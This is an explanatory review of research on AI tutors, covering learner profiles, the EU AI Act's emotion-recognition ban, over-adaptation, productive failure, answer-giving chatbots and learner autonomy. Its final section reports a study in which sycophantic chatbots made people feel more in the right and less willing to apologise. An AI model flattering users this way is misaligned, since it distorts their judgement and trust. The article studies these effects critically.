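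Hatchett and colleagues also tested traits that, unlike learning styles, don't sound relevant to teaching, such as having two siblings. They described one learner with 15 traits from a questionnaire on motivation and study habits and eight irrelevant ones, then removed each trait in turn to see how much GPT-5.2's choice of strategies changed. Most of the irrelevant traits had little effect, but liking crosswords and preferring physical books changed the choice. Critical thinking, which the experts considered important, had little effect.

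The researchers found no reliable relationship between how relevant the experts rated a trait and how much it changed the plan (rank correlation about 0.11). With only one learner and 23 traits, they could have missed a moderate relationship, and some of the small changes may be random variation between runs. The result is still a reason to keep profiles short, because each extra fact about a student might change her lesson for no good reason.

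### Frustration, confusion and the EU's ban

A learner's emotional state is harder to judge than her knowledge, because a tutor can't test it with a practice problem. It might infer frustration from phrases like "this is stupid", repeated mistakes or shorter replies, but all of these have other explanations. "I don't get it" could come from a student who is confused, or from one who is bored and wants the answer. A student writing in her second language may sound blunt when she is content.

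If the tutor wrongly guesses that a student is frustrated, it may offer an easier problem that she doesn't need. Even when the guess is correct, she may not need help. In the experiment with always-wrong maths feedback, learners felt more confused and still improved. The earlier study in which user profiles changed how accurately models judged emotions suggests that these judgements can also depend on the student's background. A tutor can avoid some of this guesswork by asking the student how she is getting on.

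A classroom teacher can notice a confused expression, but European law restricts AI tutors from doing the same through a camera or microphone. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers doubted the scientific basis of such systems and worried about the power that schools and employers have over people. According to EPALE, the EU's online platform for adult learning, the ban covers systems that assess students' attention or motivation by recognising their emotions.

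The ban has applied since February 2025 and is still in force. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that the amendment added bans on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, from the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that it also gave companies until 2 December 2027 to meet the rules for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition. For emotion recognition, the delay covers only uses that the Act permits, such as in a call centre, so it doesn't give schools more time.

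A tutor that infers frustration only from what a student types is probably outside the ban. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, meaning data obtained by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change to the text, shows no change to either definition. The ban itself doesn't use the term "emotion recognition system", but the European Commission's guidelines also limit the ban to systems that use biometric data. According to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, the guidelines list inferring emotions from written text as an example of what the ban doesn't cover.

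*EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the guidelines count keystrokes as biometric data. A school's AI tutor could therefore respond to the words "I give up", but could not infer anger from how fast or unevenly the student typed them. If the student spoke instead, the tutor could use her words but not her tone of voice.

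This boundary could still move. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. The reasons for the ban also apply partly to text, since a guess based on a short message can be unreliable, and a school has the same power over a student whether it watches her face or reads her messages. But a student can choose her words more easily than her expression, so reading them is less intrusive.

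It is also unclear which online courses count as education. The guidelines treat emotion detection in an online language course as outside the ban, while the Dutch data protection authority includes online and distance learning. The Future of Privacy Forum says the Act doesn't settle whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function, as most AI tutors would. The line between emotions and physical states is just as hard to apply. Fatigue doesn't count as an emotion, so the ban would allow a camera system to label a student tired but not bored, even though drooping eyelids could suggest either.

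## Over-adaptation and the loss of challenge

An AI tutor can identify a student's preferences correctly and still teach her badly. Suppose she finds long problems tiring, likes to see the answer straight away and loves basketball. If the tutor gives her short problems, instant answers and only basketball examples, she will probably enjoy the lesson and get most of it right, but she may learn very little.

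Over-adaptation is tailoring that fits the learner's present level or preferences so closely that it reduces learning. It takes three forms:

- **Tasks that are too easy:** the system keeps choosing problems that the student can already solve.
- **Help that comes too early or is too complete:** the tutor supplies steps that the student could have worked out.
- **Examples that are too narrow:** every example comes from something the student already likes, so she never sees the idea anywhere else.

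Easy work alone doesn't prove over-adaptation, since a nervous beginner may need a few easy problems. An evaluator would have to show that the student would have learned more from less closely tailored teaching, such as harder problems or later hints. The simpler explanations that models wrote for low-income students could do similar harm, but in those cases the models guessed a student's level from her background. Over-adaptation can happen even when the tutor's information about the student is accurate.

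Too much help can look the same as good scaffolding on any single problem. A tutor might help a student with the OpenStax cart problem by choosing which objects to treat as one system. If it still makes that choice ten problems later, when the student could do it herself, it is over-adapting. An evaluator therefore has to look at a series of problems, not just one conversation, to see whether the tutor stops helping.

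### Failing first and learning more

Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulty" for a condition that makes practice harder but improves later memory or transfer. In an experiment by Roediger and Karpicke (2006), students read a short passage and then either reread it or tried to write down what they remembered. Rereading led to better recall after five minutes (81 percent compared with 75 percent) but worse recall after a week (42 percent compared with 56 percent). Software that chose a study method by its results at the end of each lesson would therefore pick rereading, even though students would remember less a week later.

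Not every difficulty is desirable. Confusing instructions also make a task harder, but learners spend the extra effort decoding the instructions and learn nothing about the subject from it.

*Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes a more demanding method, in which students attempt a problem they almost certainly can't solve before having a lesson on it. Kapur tested it in 2012 with 133 ninth-graders in Singapore, who learned about standard deviation over four 50-minute lessons. Some classes first spent 40 minutes trying to invent a formula to show which of three footballers was the most consistent. Each player had averaged 14 goals a year over 20 years, with a low of 9 and a high of 19, so neither the average nor the range could separate them. Their standard deviations were 2.6, 2.4 and 3.4 goals.

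Each group came up with about six approaches, but none found the standard deviation or any other formula that worked well. The teacher then compared their attempts and taught the standard method. In the other classes, the same teacher explained the method with worked examples before students solved the same problem.

On a test the next day, students who had failed first were better at explaining why the formula works and at solving problems on a related idea they had not been taught. They were no worse at calculating a standard deviation. But Kapur used existing classes and did not assign students at random, so the classes may have differed from the start. Students who produced more solutions also learned more, but they might simply have been better at maths.

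The wider evidence is fairly strong. Kapur and Roll report a 2021 meta-analysis by Sinha and Kapur of 166 comparisons and more than 12,000 participants. Students who tried the problem first did better on understanding and transfer by an average of 0.36 SD (95 percent range 0.20 to 0.51). The advantage reached 0.58 SD in studies that followed the method's design principles most closely. This larger effect is encouraging if the principles matter, but it also makes it easy for supporters to dismiss any study that finds no benefit by saying it didn't follow them closely enough.

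Kapur and Roll suggest using the method for three to five big ideas in a semester, rather than for every lesson. They found no advantage for routine procedures such as calculating a mean. The method works better with older students, and there is little evidence outside science and maths.

An AI tutor that offered the formula after two minutes would end this exercise before it had done any good. To use productive failure, the tutor would still have to teach the formula after letting students struggle, because the method only delays the explanation.

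### When difficulty defeats the learner

Cognitive load theory gives the main reason to be careful with difficulty. People can hold only a few things in working memory at once. Some of the load on working memory comes from the ideas themselves, and some is avoidable, such as searching for a method or matching a diagram to text on another page. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that avoidable load can use up the working memory a student needs for learning.

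A student who knows slopes well can treat "slope 2/3" as a single item, while a beginner has to remember what the rise and run are and which to divide by the other. If the beginner gets a hard problem about parallel lines with no guidance, she may spend the whole lesson trying to work out how to start and have nothing useful to remember afterwards. Supporters of direct instruction therefore want students to see the method before they have to apply it.

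The two theories conflict less than they appear to. Kapur's students had never met standard deviation, but they knew about averages, graphs and subtraction, so they could make some progress. A student with no relevant knowledge can't fail productively. Kapur and Roll also advise choosing problems that need little calculation and let students advance in small steps, which keeps the avoidable load low. The theories still differ on whether the problem or the method should come first when a student knows enough to make a reasonable attempt.

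Help that aids a novice can hinder someone who knows more, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* describes several studies in which readers who knew little about a topic understood a fuller text better, while knowledgeable readers understood a sparser one better. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* mentions a similar result for animations, where additional explanatory text helped novices but experts did better without it. According to *Rethinking pre-training*, detailed guidance may distract knowledgeable learners because they still have to process explanations they don't need.

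Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports on a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, which combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Students with little prior knowledge learned about 0.51 SD more with a lot of support than with little. Students with more prior knowledge learned about 0.43 SD more with little support than with a lot. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Few of the studies took place in primary schools.

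This tendency does not always hold. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* describes the findings on prior knowledge as contradictory and cites a study in which worked examples of mathematical argument were particularly effective for students who already knew more. Those students may have been better at picking out the relevant parts.

Expertise reversal is a good argument for tailoring, because any fixed amount of help will be wrong for some students. But it also means a tutor can start to over-adapt without changing what it does. Step-by-step explanations that suited a student in September may hold her back by November.

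"Expertise" here refers to knowledge of a specific task, not to general ability or professional skill, as the Chartered College article points out. A student might be an expert at adding vectors but a novice at friction, and meet both in the same problem. A tutor cannot tell from a profile entry such as "advanced in physics" which step needs an explanation.

### Why easy tasks hide progress

A system that keeps tasks easy may also be slow to notice when a student is ready for harder ones. A simple model can illustrate this. Let a be the student's ability and d the difficulty of a task, measured on the same scale. The probability of success is

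p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)).

When ability equals difficulty, the student succeeds half the time. For a success rate of p, the gap between ability a and difficulty d is a − d = ln(p / (1 − p)). For a student to succeed on 95 percent of tasks, the system has to set the task difficulty ln 19, or 2.94 units, below her ability. For 75 percent success, the gap is ln 3, or 1.10 units.

Each answer gives the system some information about the student's ability. In this model the amount is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. That is 0.0475 per task at 95 percent success and 0.1875 at 75 percent, so the system needs about four of the easier tasks to get as much information as one harder task provides. Easier tasks provide less because the student was likely to answer them correctly anyway.

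Now suppose that the student's ability rises by one unit while the tasks stay the same.

| Original success rate | Information per task | Expected score out of 20 before | Expected score out of 20 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0475 | 19.0 | 19.6 |
| 75% | 0.1875 | 15.0 | 17.8 |

A real improvement adds about half a correct answer on the easy tasks, which is too little to distinguish from luck, but nearly three on the harder tasks, which could still be luck but is much easier to notice.

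This illustration is not evidence that 75 percent is the best target. Information is highest at 50 percent success, but a student who fails half the time may give up. The model leaves out motivation, lucky guesses and how much a student learns from each task. A real system could also use other signs of progress, such as how long the student takes.

### Personalised difficulty in a Python course

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, faced an extreme version of this measurement problem. On their platform for learning Python programming, students had to solve each exercise before moving on, and could resubmit as often as they liked. Everyone who continued therefore succeeded eventually, so eventual success could not be used to measure their ability. Success on the first try was almost as uninformative, because even students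 who understood the exercise usually made a small error when typing the code.

The researchers used a language model to look for better evidence. It went through each student's submissions and counted only those that changed the logic of the code, ignoring corrected typos and new spacing. It also rated whether the student's conversations with the platform's chatbot were productive, for example because she asked for an explanation and not just the answer. A separate algorithm used this to estimate where the student had started, how fast she was learning and how far she was likely to get. It then simulated many sequences of problems and chose the next difficulty level from the sequence with the best predicted performance.

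The trial ran from January to June 2025 in ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same lectures, problem bank and GPT-4o chatbot, which had instructions not to give away answers. The researchers randomly assigned each student to the adaptive sequence or to a fixed one that went from easy to hard. Only the sequence differed, so the trial is more informative about tailoring than most trials of whole tutors.

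On a written exam without computers, the adaptive group scored 0.15 SD higher, with a 95 percent range from about 0.02 to 0.28. Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.01 SD). The results cover 770 of the 1,047 students. The researchers excluded those who dropped out, seemed to have cheated or were not comparable for other reasons. They found no significant difference in dropout between the groups.

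Chung and colleagues describe the gain as equivalent to six to nine months of schooling, assuming that students normally improve by 0.2 to 0.3 SD in a year. That estimate comes from other subjects and countries, and Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The students had also volunteered for a course that could help their college applications, so the result may not apply to students who are behind or reluctant.

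The adaptive group did about as many problems as the other group but, according to The Hechinger Report, spent about an hour practising per module, compared with half an hour or less. A statistical analysis by Chung and colleagues suggests that the extra time and attempts account for nearly all of the gain. The analysis can't prove this, because students chose how long to work, and the most determined may both practise longer and score higher. The Socratic tutor in Asher and colleagues' experiment also nearly doubled practice time. In Taipei, though, only the choice of problems could have caused the average difference in time, so the extra effort is arguably a benefit of the tailoring.

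Students with the adaptive sequence got harder problems on average, whereas over-adaptation would have given them easier ones. The design made it difficult to stick to easy problems. Homework typically involved 15 problems per module, and everyone had to complete at least two medium, two hard and two very hard ones. The algorithm also aimed for the highest predicted performance. One that aimed for a high success rate or good ratings from students might have chosen much easier problems.

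Chung and colleagues argue that harder problems alone don't explain the gain. In an earlier pilot, where difficulty varied at random, harder problems seemed to help only students who already knew some Python. But that analysis included just 28 students, and in the main trial the students who benefited were beginners. The evidence is too limited to show which level of difficulty suits which students.

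The trial shows that a system can tailor difficulty and improve learning, but not how much students lose when a system makes tasks too easy, because no group received a sequence designed to keep them comfortable.

### Answers on request

The evidence of harm is much stronger for help that is too complete. In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 at a large high school in Turkey. They reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, and the final version appeared in a journal in 2025.

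Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 percent of the term's maths. A teacher first reviewed a topic, and then students worked on practice problems. They then took an exam without books or laptops, in which each question closely resembled one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam both counted towards their grades, so students had a reason to take the practice seriously but also to get the answers by any available means.

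The researchers assigned whole classes to three kinds of practice. One group had only its notes and textbook. Another also had GPT Base, a chat window similar to ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with more careful instructions. The scores below are out of 100 and come from the regression results in the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

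| Practice with | Practice score | Change from books only | Exam score | Change from books only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | – | 32.1 | – |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | +48% | 26.7 | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | +127% | 31.7 | No significant change |

The 17 percent drop is relative to the books-only group's average and equals 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations, with a 95 percent range from roughly 1 to 10 points. For GPT Tutor, the range runs from about 3 points worse to 2 points better, so a large benefit for learning is unlikely despite the much higher practice scores.

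One practice problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Base received the problem and an instruction to tutor the student while following her requests carefully, so it would usually give her an answer if she asked. GPT Tutor also received the correct answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and advice from teachers to ask what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines if she hadn't started, and to warn her that the equation wasn't yet in the form that shows the slope if she said the slope was 2. It was also told not to give her the full solution.

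GPT Base was right only 51 percent of the time when the researchers asked it each of the 57 practice problems ten times. They tested whether its false explanations, rather than too much help, had caused the drop in exam scores. If faulty reasoning had misled students, they should have lost more marks on exam questions that matched the problems GPT Base often reasoned about wrongly, but the researchers found no such effect. Arithmetic mistakes may have had a small effect.

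The records suggest that students using GPT Base copied its answers. Their most common message was a request for the answer. GPT Base's arithmetic mistakes lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning mistakes, although high-school students who were following the steps should have caught more of the arithmetic ones. Students with GPT Tutor sent more messages, and over the four sessions they more often asked for help with a step or tried the problem themselves.

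Students with GPT Base didn't realise that they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam when they hadn't. If a tutor adjusted its help according to such impressions, nothing would prompt it to change. Students who rely on a tutor this way may also get less practice at managing their own learning, but the loss that Bastani and colleagues measured was in maths.

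GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in having the solutions and in withholding them from students, so the experiment can't show exactly how much each change helped. Students took the exam straight after practice, which leaves the longer-term effect unknown. The experiment also used GPT-4, which is long out of date. A current model would get nearly all of these problems right, which would raise practice scores, but copying its answers would take no more thought.

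Neither version had a learner profile, so the experiment didn't test personalisation in that sense. GPT Base over-adapted to the student's immediate request. GPT Tutor was arguably more personal, since it asked about her work and responded to her particular mistake. The experiment therefore gives no reason to avoid tailored help, but strong reason not to let a student's wish for the answer decide how much help she gets.

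A general-purpose assistant tends to give students solutions and explanations rather than prompt them to work problems out. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) classified 14,637 replies that GPT-4o-mini, an old OpenAI model, gave to 203 students on a university AI course. The model's only standing instruction was to be a helpful assistant. Fifty-five percent of the replies gave a complete solution, and another 40 percent explained an approach in detail. Only 2.3 percent gave a hint or asked the student to try something. The true share of complete solutions was probably higher, because a human check of a sample found that the automatic classifier mistook solutions for explanations more often than the reverse.

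Students most often asked the model to write something else after it gave them a complete solution, and most often asked about a concept after it gave them an explanation. Students who want to understand probably ask for explanations in the first place, so this doesn't show that explanations made them more curious. Lee and colleagues also found no consistent link between how much help students had received and their later exam scores, but nearly everyone had received a great deal of help, so they had little chance of finding one.

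Complete help doesn't always do harm. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 participants, in which those who got maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those who got no help. The students in Turkey who practised without AI had more support than this second group, because they had their textbooks and notes and a teacher had just reviewed the topic.

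Cognitive load theory suggests that a full solution can be very useful to a novice who studies it, because it shows her a method she could not have found herself. Students who copy a solution just to finish an exercise learn little from it. Lee and colleagues refer to the "assistance dilemma", in which too little help leaves a student stuck and too much does her thinking for her. As a compromise, a tutor can show a full solution to one problem, then give the student a similar problem to solve without it.

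### Examples from a single interest

The case against narrow examples is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it properly with AI-written content. In the opinion article *AI over-personalisation can hinder learning*, Charles (2025) worries that algorithms will keep reinforcing existing preferences and strengths, so that students never struggle with anything unfamiliar. The article offers no data on how often this happens.

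Narrow examples could lead a learner to overgeneralise. Suppose a basketball fan learns Newton's third law from a player pushing on the floor, a hand pushing on the ball, and the ball bouncing off the backboard. The two bodies touch in each case, so she could reasonably conclude that forces come in pairs only when things are in contact. Every further example of this kind would fit her conclusion. An example with two magnets, or with the Moon and the Earth pulling on each other across empty space, would show her that she was wrong.

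Older experiments on concrete examples support part of this concern. Kaminski, Sloutsky and Heckler (2008) taught college students a simple mathematical system using either abstract symbols or familiar objects, such as measuring cups of liquid. The students then had to apply the same rules to an unfamiliar game. Those who had learned with symbols did much better, perhaps because the others associated the rules with the objects.

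Critics objected that the new game was itself rather abstract, so it favoured students who had practised with symbols. De Bock and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment and added a test that used a concrete situation. Students who had learned from concrete examples did better on that test. So a familiar example doesn't always prevent transfer, and students' ability to apply an idea depends partly on how closely the new problem resembles the ones they practised. This is a reason for a student who will face exam questions about rockets, magnets and boats to practise with other examples besides basketball.

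Kapur and Roll recommend that a series of tasks keep some features the same and change others. For example, the structure of a problem can stay constant while the story around it changes, which helps students see what matters. A language model could easily start with a basketball rebound, move on to a swimmer pushing off a wall, and finish with two magnets, asking each time which two bodies push or pull on each other. The student still starts with a familiar example, and the last one tests whether she can apply the idea outside basketball.

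Studies of tailored examples, including the vocabulary experiment by Leong and colleagues and Google's trial of Learn Your Way, haven't compared examples based on one interest with examples based on several. Learn Your Way may avoid the worst of the lack of variety because it keeps some of the chapter's original examples. A tutor that makes up every example during a conversation has no original chapter to draw on, so its developers would have to ask for variety in its instructions.

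## Learner autonomy

A tutor that won't give the answer on request may help a student learn more, but it also overrules her. Whether that makes her less autonomous depends on what the word means. Delikoura and colleagues list a loss of student agency among the risks of language models, and describe agency as shaping one's own learning through choice, responsibility and reflection. A tutor can affect these in different ways, so it helps to separate three senses of learner autonomy:

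- **Choice:** the learner decides what to study, with which materials and towards what goal.
- **Self-regulation:** she can plan her study, notice whether it is working and change course if it isn't.
- **Independence of judgement:** she weighs claims for herself, including the tutor's.

A system can increase one aspect of learner autonomy while reducing another. If a student can ask for anything and always asks for the answer, she has plenty of choice but little practice at checking her own understanding. A tutor that makes her write a plan before every problem gives her less choice, but may make her better at planning. Another student might follow a revision timetable she made herself and ask the tutor after each essay whether her argument is convincing. She manages her study well, but if she always accepts the tutor's judgement, she isn't learning to judge an argument herself.

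### Does deciding for learners weaken their ability to decide?

The main worry about tailoring and autonomy can be set out as an argument:

1. A tailored system decides what the learner does next.
2. Deciding what to do next is a skill that needs practice.
3. So the learner practises it less.
4. So the skill weakens.

Untailored teaching also gives learners little choice over what comes next. A textbook has a fixed order, and a teacher chooses topics and homework for the whole class. Neither group in the Taipei programming trial had much choice of problems, for example. The worry about autonomy is more convincing outside lessons. A teacher with 30 pupils can't direct every step of their work, so pupils usually decide what to revise at home and when to ask for help. An AI tutor on a phone could take over those decisions too.

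Making decisions about one's own learning can reasonably be called a skill. *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard model of self-regulated learning in which students set goals and plan, monitor their work, then assess the result and adjust their approach. *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning* (Yi, Chen and Wang, 2026) cites evidence that teaching can improve such skills. (Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking.) But leaving learners to decide is different from teaching them to decide well, and novices often choose badly.

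### Pupils who ignored their own judgement

In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) asked 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 to explore six science problems with ChatGPT 3.5, a very old model, in a one-hour session. Each problem came with a suggested question for ChatGPT, either precise or vague. Pupils judged whether the question was good, and could then use it or write their own.

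Pupils used 85 percent of the suggestions they judged to be good and 76 percent of those they judged to be bad. Many also stopped asking before they had a full explanation. Writing a better question takes effort, and the pupils may not have cared much about a researcher's task. Poor judgement can't fully explain their behaviour, because they often used suggestions they had judged to be bad.

A much longer experiment found something similar among chess players. *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) reports that it involved 216 chess club members who had trained for at least a year, about half of them 18 or younger. *Research platform overview* (Poulidis) describes 12 weeks of practice on an app that gave everyone the same automatic tips. One group could also ask for help that revealed the solution.

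*When does AI assistance undermine learning*, from Knowledge at Wharton, reports that players who could ask for help improved by 30 percent, while those who had only the automatic tips improved by 64 percent. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the players who could ask for help knew they were relying on it too much, yet used it more as the weeks went on.

These players had three months of practice at deciding when to ask for help, and their decisions apparently got worse, which is a problem for the argument that learners need to practise deciding. However, the group with more control could also get more help, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of control. A third group that received the same extra help at times chosen by the system would show how much of the harm came from the players' choices.

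Asking for help can also be good self-regulation. *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes instrumental help-seeking, which supports learning, from executive help-seeking, which can undermine it. Asking for a hint to help finish a proof is instrumental, while asking the tutor to finish it is executive.

A tutor's design influences what kind of help students seek. In a short logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked a simulated assistant for help more often when the penalty for asking was smaller. Those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone, although this may be because weaker solvers asked more. A small delay before a full solution might therefore change what help students seek while leaving the choice to them.

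### Choosing the task and choosing the help

The evidence on learner control looks different when learners choose their tasks. Chernikova, Sommerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Personalization through adaptivity or adaptability*, combined 217 studies of simulations in higher education, such as practice diagnosing an invented patient. They compared simulations that adjust themselves to the learner with ones that the learner adjusts.

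The average effect was 0.98 SD when the system adjusted the help, 0.75 when learners adjusted it, and 0.92 when everyone got the same help. The average effect was 1.10 when learners had some control over the order of tasks and 0.87 when the order was fixed. None of these differences was statistically significant. The table separates learners who were new to the kind of situation in the simulation from those who already knew it, with the number of studies in brackets.

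| Who adjusted the help | Order of tasks | Effect for novices (SD) | Effect for experienced learners (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Fixed | 0.68 (38) | 0.93 (36) |
| Nobody | Learner's choice | 1.37 (9) | 1.08 (10) |
| System | Fixed | 0.92 (9) | 1.02 (6) |
| System | Learner's choice | 0.39 (3) | 2.11 (4) |
| Learner | Fixed | 0.27 (2) | 1.33 (2) |
| Learner | Learner's choice | 0.52 (4) | 0.92 (3) |

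Novices did best when they chose the order of tasks and everyone got the same help. They did poorly when they had to decide how much help they needed, perhaps because that requires knowing what they don't understand. Chernikova and colleagues suggest that in a well-designed simulation, many different orders work about equally well, so learners can enjoy the choice with little effect on how much they learn. They advise giving learners control over things they can manage or that matter less for learning.

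That advice is sensible, but several rows of the table rest on only two to four studies. Each effect also compares a simulation with no simulation, so differences between rows may come from the subject or the students. Chernikova and colleagues report that giving learners control of both help and order was significantly worse than personalising nothing (0.71 against 0.85). But their standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.22 on that 0.14 gap, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

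The meta-analysis also can't test the claim that a system weakens learners by deciding what comes next, because no system in the studies chose the order of tasks to suit the learner. About 85 percent of the studies came from medical education, and the search ended in December 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Chernikova and colleagues didn't compare studies by length, and they looked at what learners learned from the simulations, not whether they became better at planning.

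### An hour with ChatGPT and "metacognitive laziness"

Fan and colleagues coined the term "metacognitive laziness" for a habit of leaving planning, monitoring and checking to AI. They had 117 university students spend two hours reading and writing an essay in English, their second language, about education in 2035. For the one-hour revision that followed, the researchers randomly assigned the students to work alone, with ChatGPT, with a human writing expert, or with software that gave feedback and checklists.

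Students who had access to ChatGPT improved their essays the most, by about two points more than each of the other groups. However, they didn't gain significantly more knowledge of the topic or do better on a transfer test about AI in healthcare. The four groups also reported similar levels of intrinsic motivation, which is some evidence that such help doesn't quickly make work less satisfying.

The researchers studied self-regulation by classifying students' clicks and keystrokes. For example, they counted opening the marking criteria as working out what the task required. During revision, students with ChatGPT did this more often than students working alone, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they planned or monitored their work.

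The evidence for laziness comes from the order of the students' actions. Students with ChatGPT kept moving between the chatbot, their draft and checking the draft, while students working alone or with a human expert more often returned to the reading and the instructions. The behaviour of the group with a human expert suggests that students can get help and still consult their sources. But students with ChatGPT were also more likely to go from planning to reading, which does not suggest laziness.

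The experiment provides good evidence that students centred their revision on ChatGPT, but only weak evidence that they regulated their work less. An hour is also too short to show that their ability to regulate it declined. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) cites a study in which students who often used chatbots reported less autonomy in their learning than infrequent users. Chatbots may reduce autonomy, or students who already struggle to direct their own work may use chatbots more.

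### What 60 studies of language learning left untested

Yi, Chen and Wang reviewed 60 studies of AI and metacognition in second-language learning, published between 2016 and May 2026. Sixteen of the studies since ChatGPT's release compared learners with and without AI and reported an effect on metacognition. Thirteen found a positive effect, two a mixed effect and one a negative effect. In the study that found a negative effect, which lasted 16 weeks, students grew more dependent on automated writing assistants.

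The positive results are weaker evidence than they seem. All 56 studies since ChatGPT's release used learners' self-reports of metacognition, and 37 used no other evidence. A student whose tutor repeatedly prompts her to check her work carefully may say that she does, whether or not she does.

Only one of the 60 studies measured whether learners judged their own knowledge accurately, and its AI tool diagnosed errors rather than generating text. A student whose confidence averages 75 percent across four questions, for example, but who answers only two correctly, is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

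A second measure, called gamma, shows whether she can tell her right answers from her wrong ones. There are four ways to pair one of her right answers with one of her wrong ones. She was surer of the right answer in three of these pairs and of the wrong answer in the fourth, so gamma is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1), or 0.5. A gamma of 1 would mean that she was always surer of the right answer, and a gamma of 0 would mean that her confidence was no guide to which answer was right. A student with a low gamma will plan badly however much choice she has, because she will revise what she already knows and skip what she doesn't.

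Yi, Chen and Wang also asked whether the learner or the AI did the planning and checking in each study. If a student asks what to revise, an AI tutor might ask which topic she feels least sure of and leave the whole decision to her. It might do part of the planning by listing her recent errors and letting her choose, or do all of it by writing the timetable. Among the 18 studies that compared AI with no AI, five left the planning and checking to the learner, ten had the AI do part of it, and none had the AI do all of it. The other three didn't make this clear.

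Yi, Chen and Wang first put two studies in that last group, but an audit showed that they had classified both by their results, not by how the students used the AI. This would have made any link between use and results circular. The research therefore has not tested the situation that the argument about autonomy describes, in which a system plans for the learner over a long period. The rest of the research is not a good guide to schools either, since 55 of the 60 studies included university students.

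*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people's performance dropped sharply once they lost AI help. In a study by Bastani and colleagues, students did worse in exams after unrestricted AI help. These results support the argument that relying on AI can weaken people's ability to solve problems on their own, but they don't show that people became worse at planning.

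### Tutors that teach planning

The argument would be weaker still if a tutor taught self-regulation, the skill it might otherwise replace. Yi, Chen and Wang describe a four-week study of 68 undergraduates in which some received prompts to plan and evaluate their work with AI. Those students became better at self-regulation, particularly at choosing strategies and evaluating themselves, but didn't perform significantly better in the subject.

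*HelpCoach* (2026) found the opposite. Its system coached people in how to ask an AI for help while they solved problems. Their scores on a test of retained knowledge rose by 1.9 on average, compared with 0.3 for people who used an ordinary version. The two groups didn't differ in how they rated their own self-regulation, although some of those coached said it had stopped them from pasting in a whole problem and copying the reply.

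PsyPost's *Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it* describes another randomised experiment, with less encouraging results. Students regulated their learning well with AI support, but their performance changed significantly when the researchers removed it. Combining the AI with self-monitoring checklists was not significantly better than using the AI alone.

A fair test of whether a tutor can teach students to plan their own study would have them work without it. One group could spend a term with a tutor that plans for them, and another with a tutor that makes them plan and then shows them how well the plan worked. Both groups would then prepare alone for an exam on a new topic. If the second group made better choices about what to study and predicted their scores more accurately, they would have learned to plan.

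### Agreeable AI and independent judgement

Students often fail to notice a tutor's errors, but they also need independent judgement when a question has no single right answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this using personal conflicts, in three experiments with 2,405 US adults whose average age was 38. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict and read one reply. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat.

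People who chatted with an agreeable model rated themselves about 25 percent more "in the right" than people who chatted with a less agreeable one, and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the agreeable model more and were keener to use it again. In another experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person did not significantly change how right they felt. Labelling content "AI-generated" may therefore do little to protect a student's judgement.

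No one in the study was learning a subject, and most participants had left school long ago. The "dependence" in its title refers mainly to people's wish to use the model again after a single reply or short chat. The researchers didn't follow them to see whether they came to rely on it.

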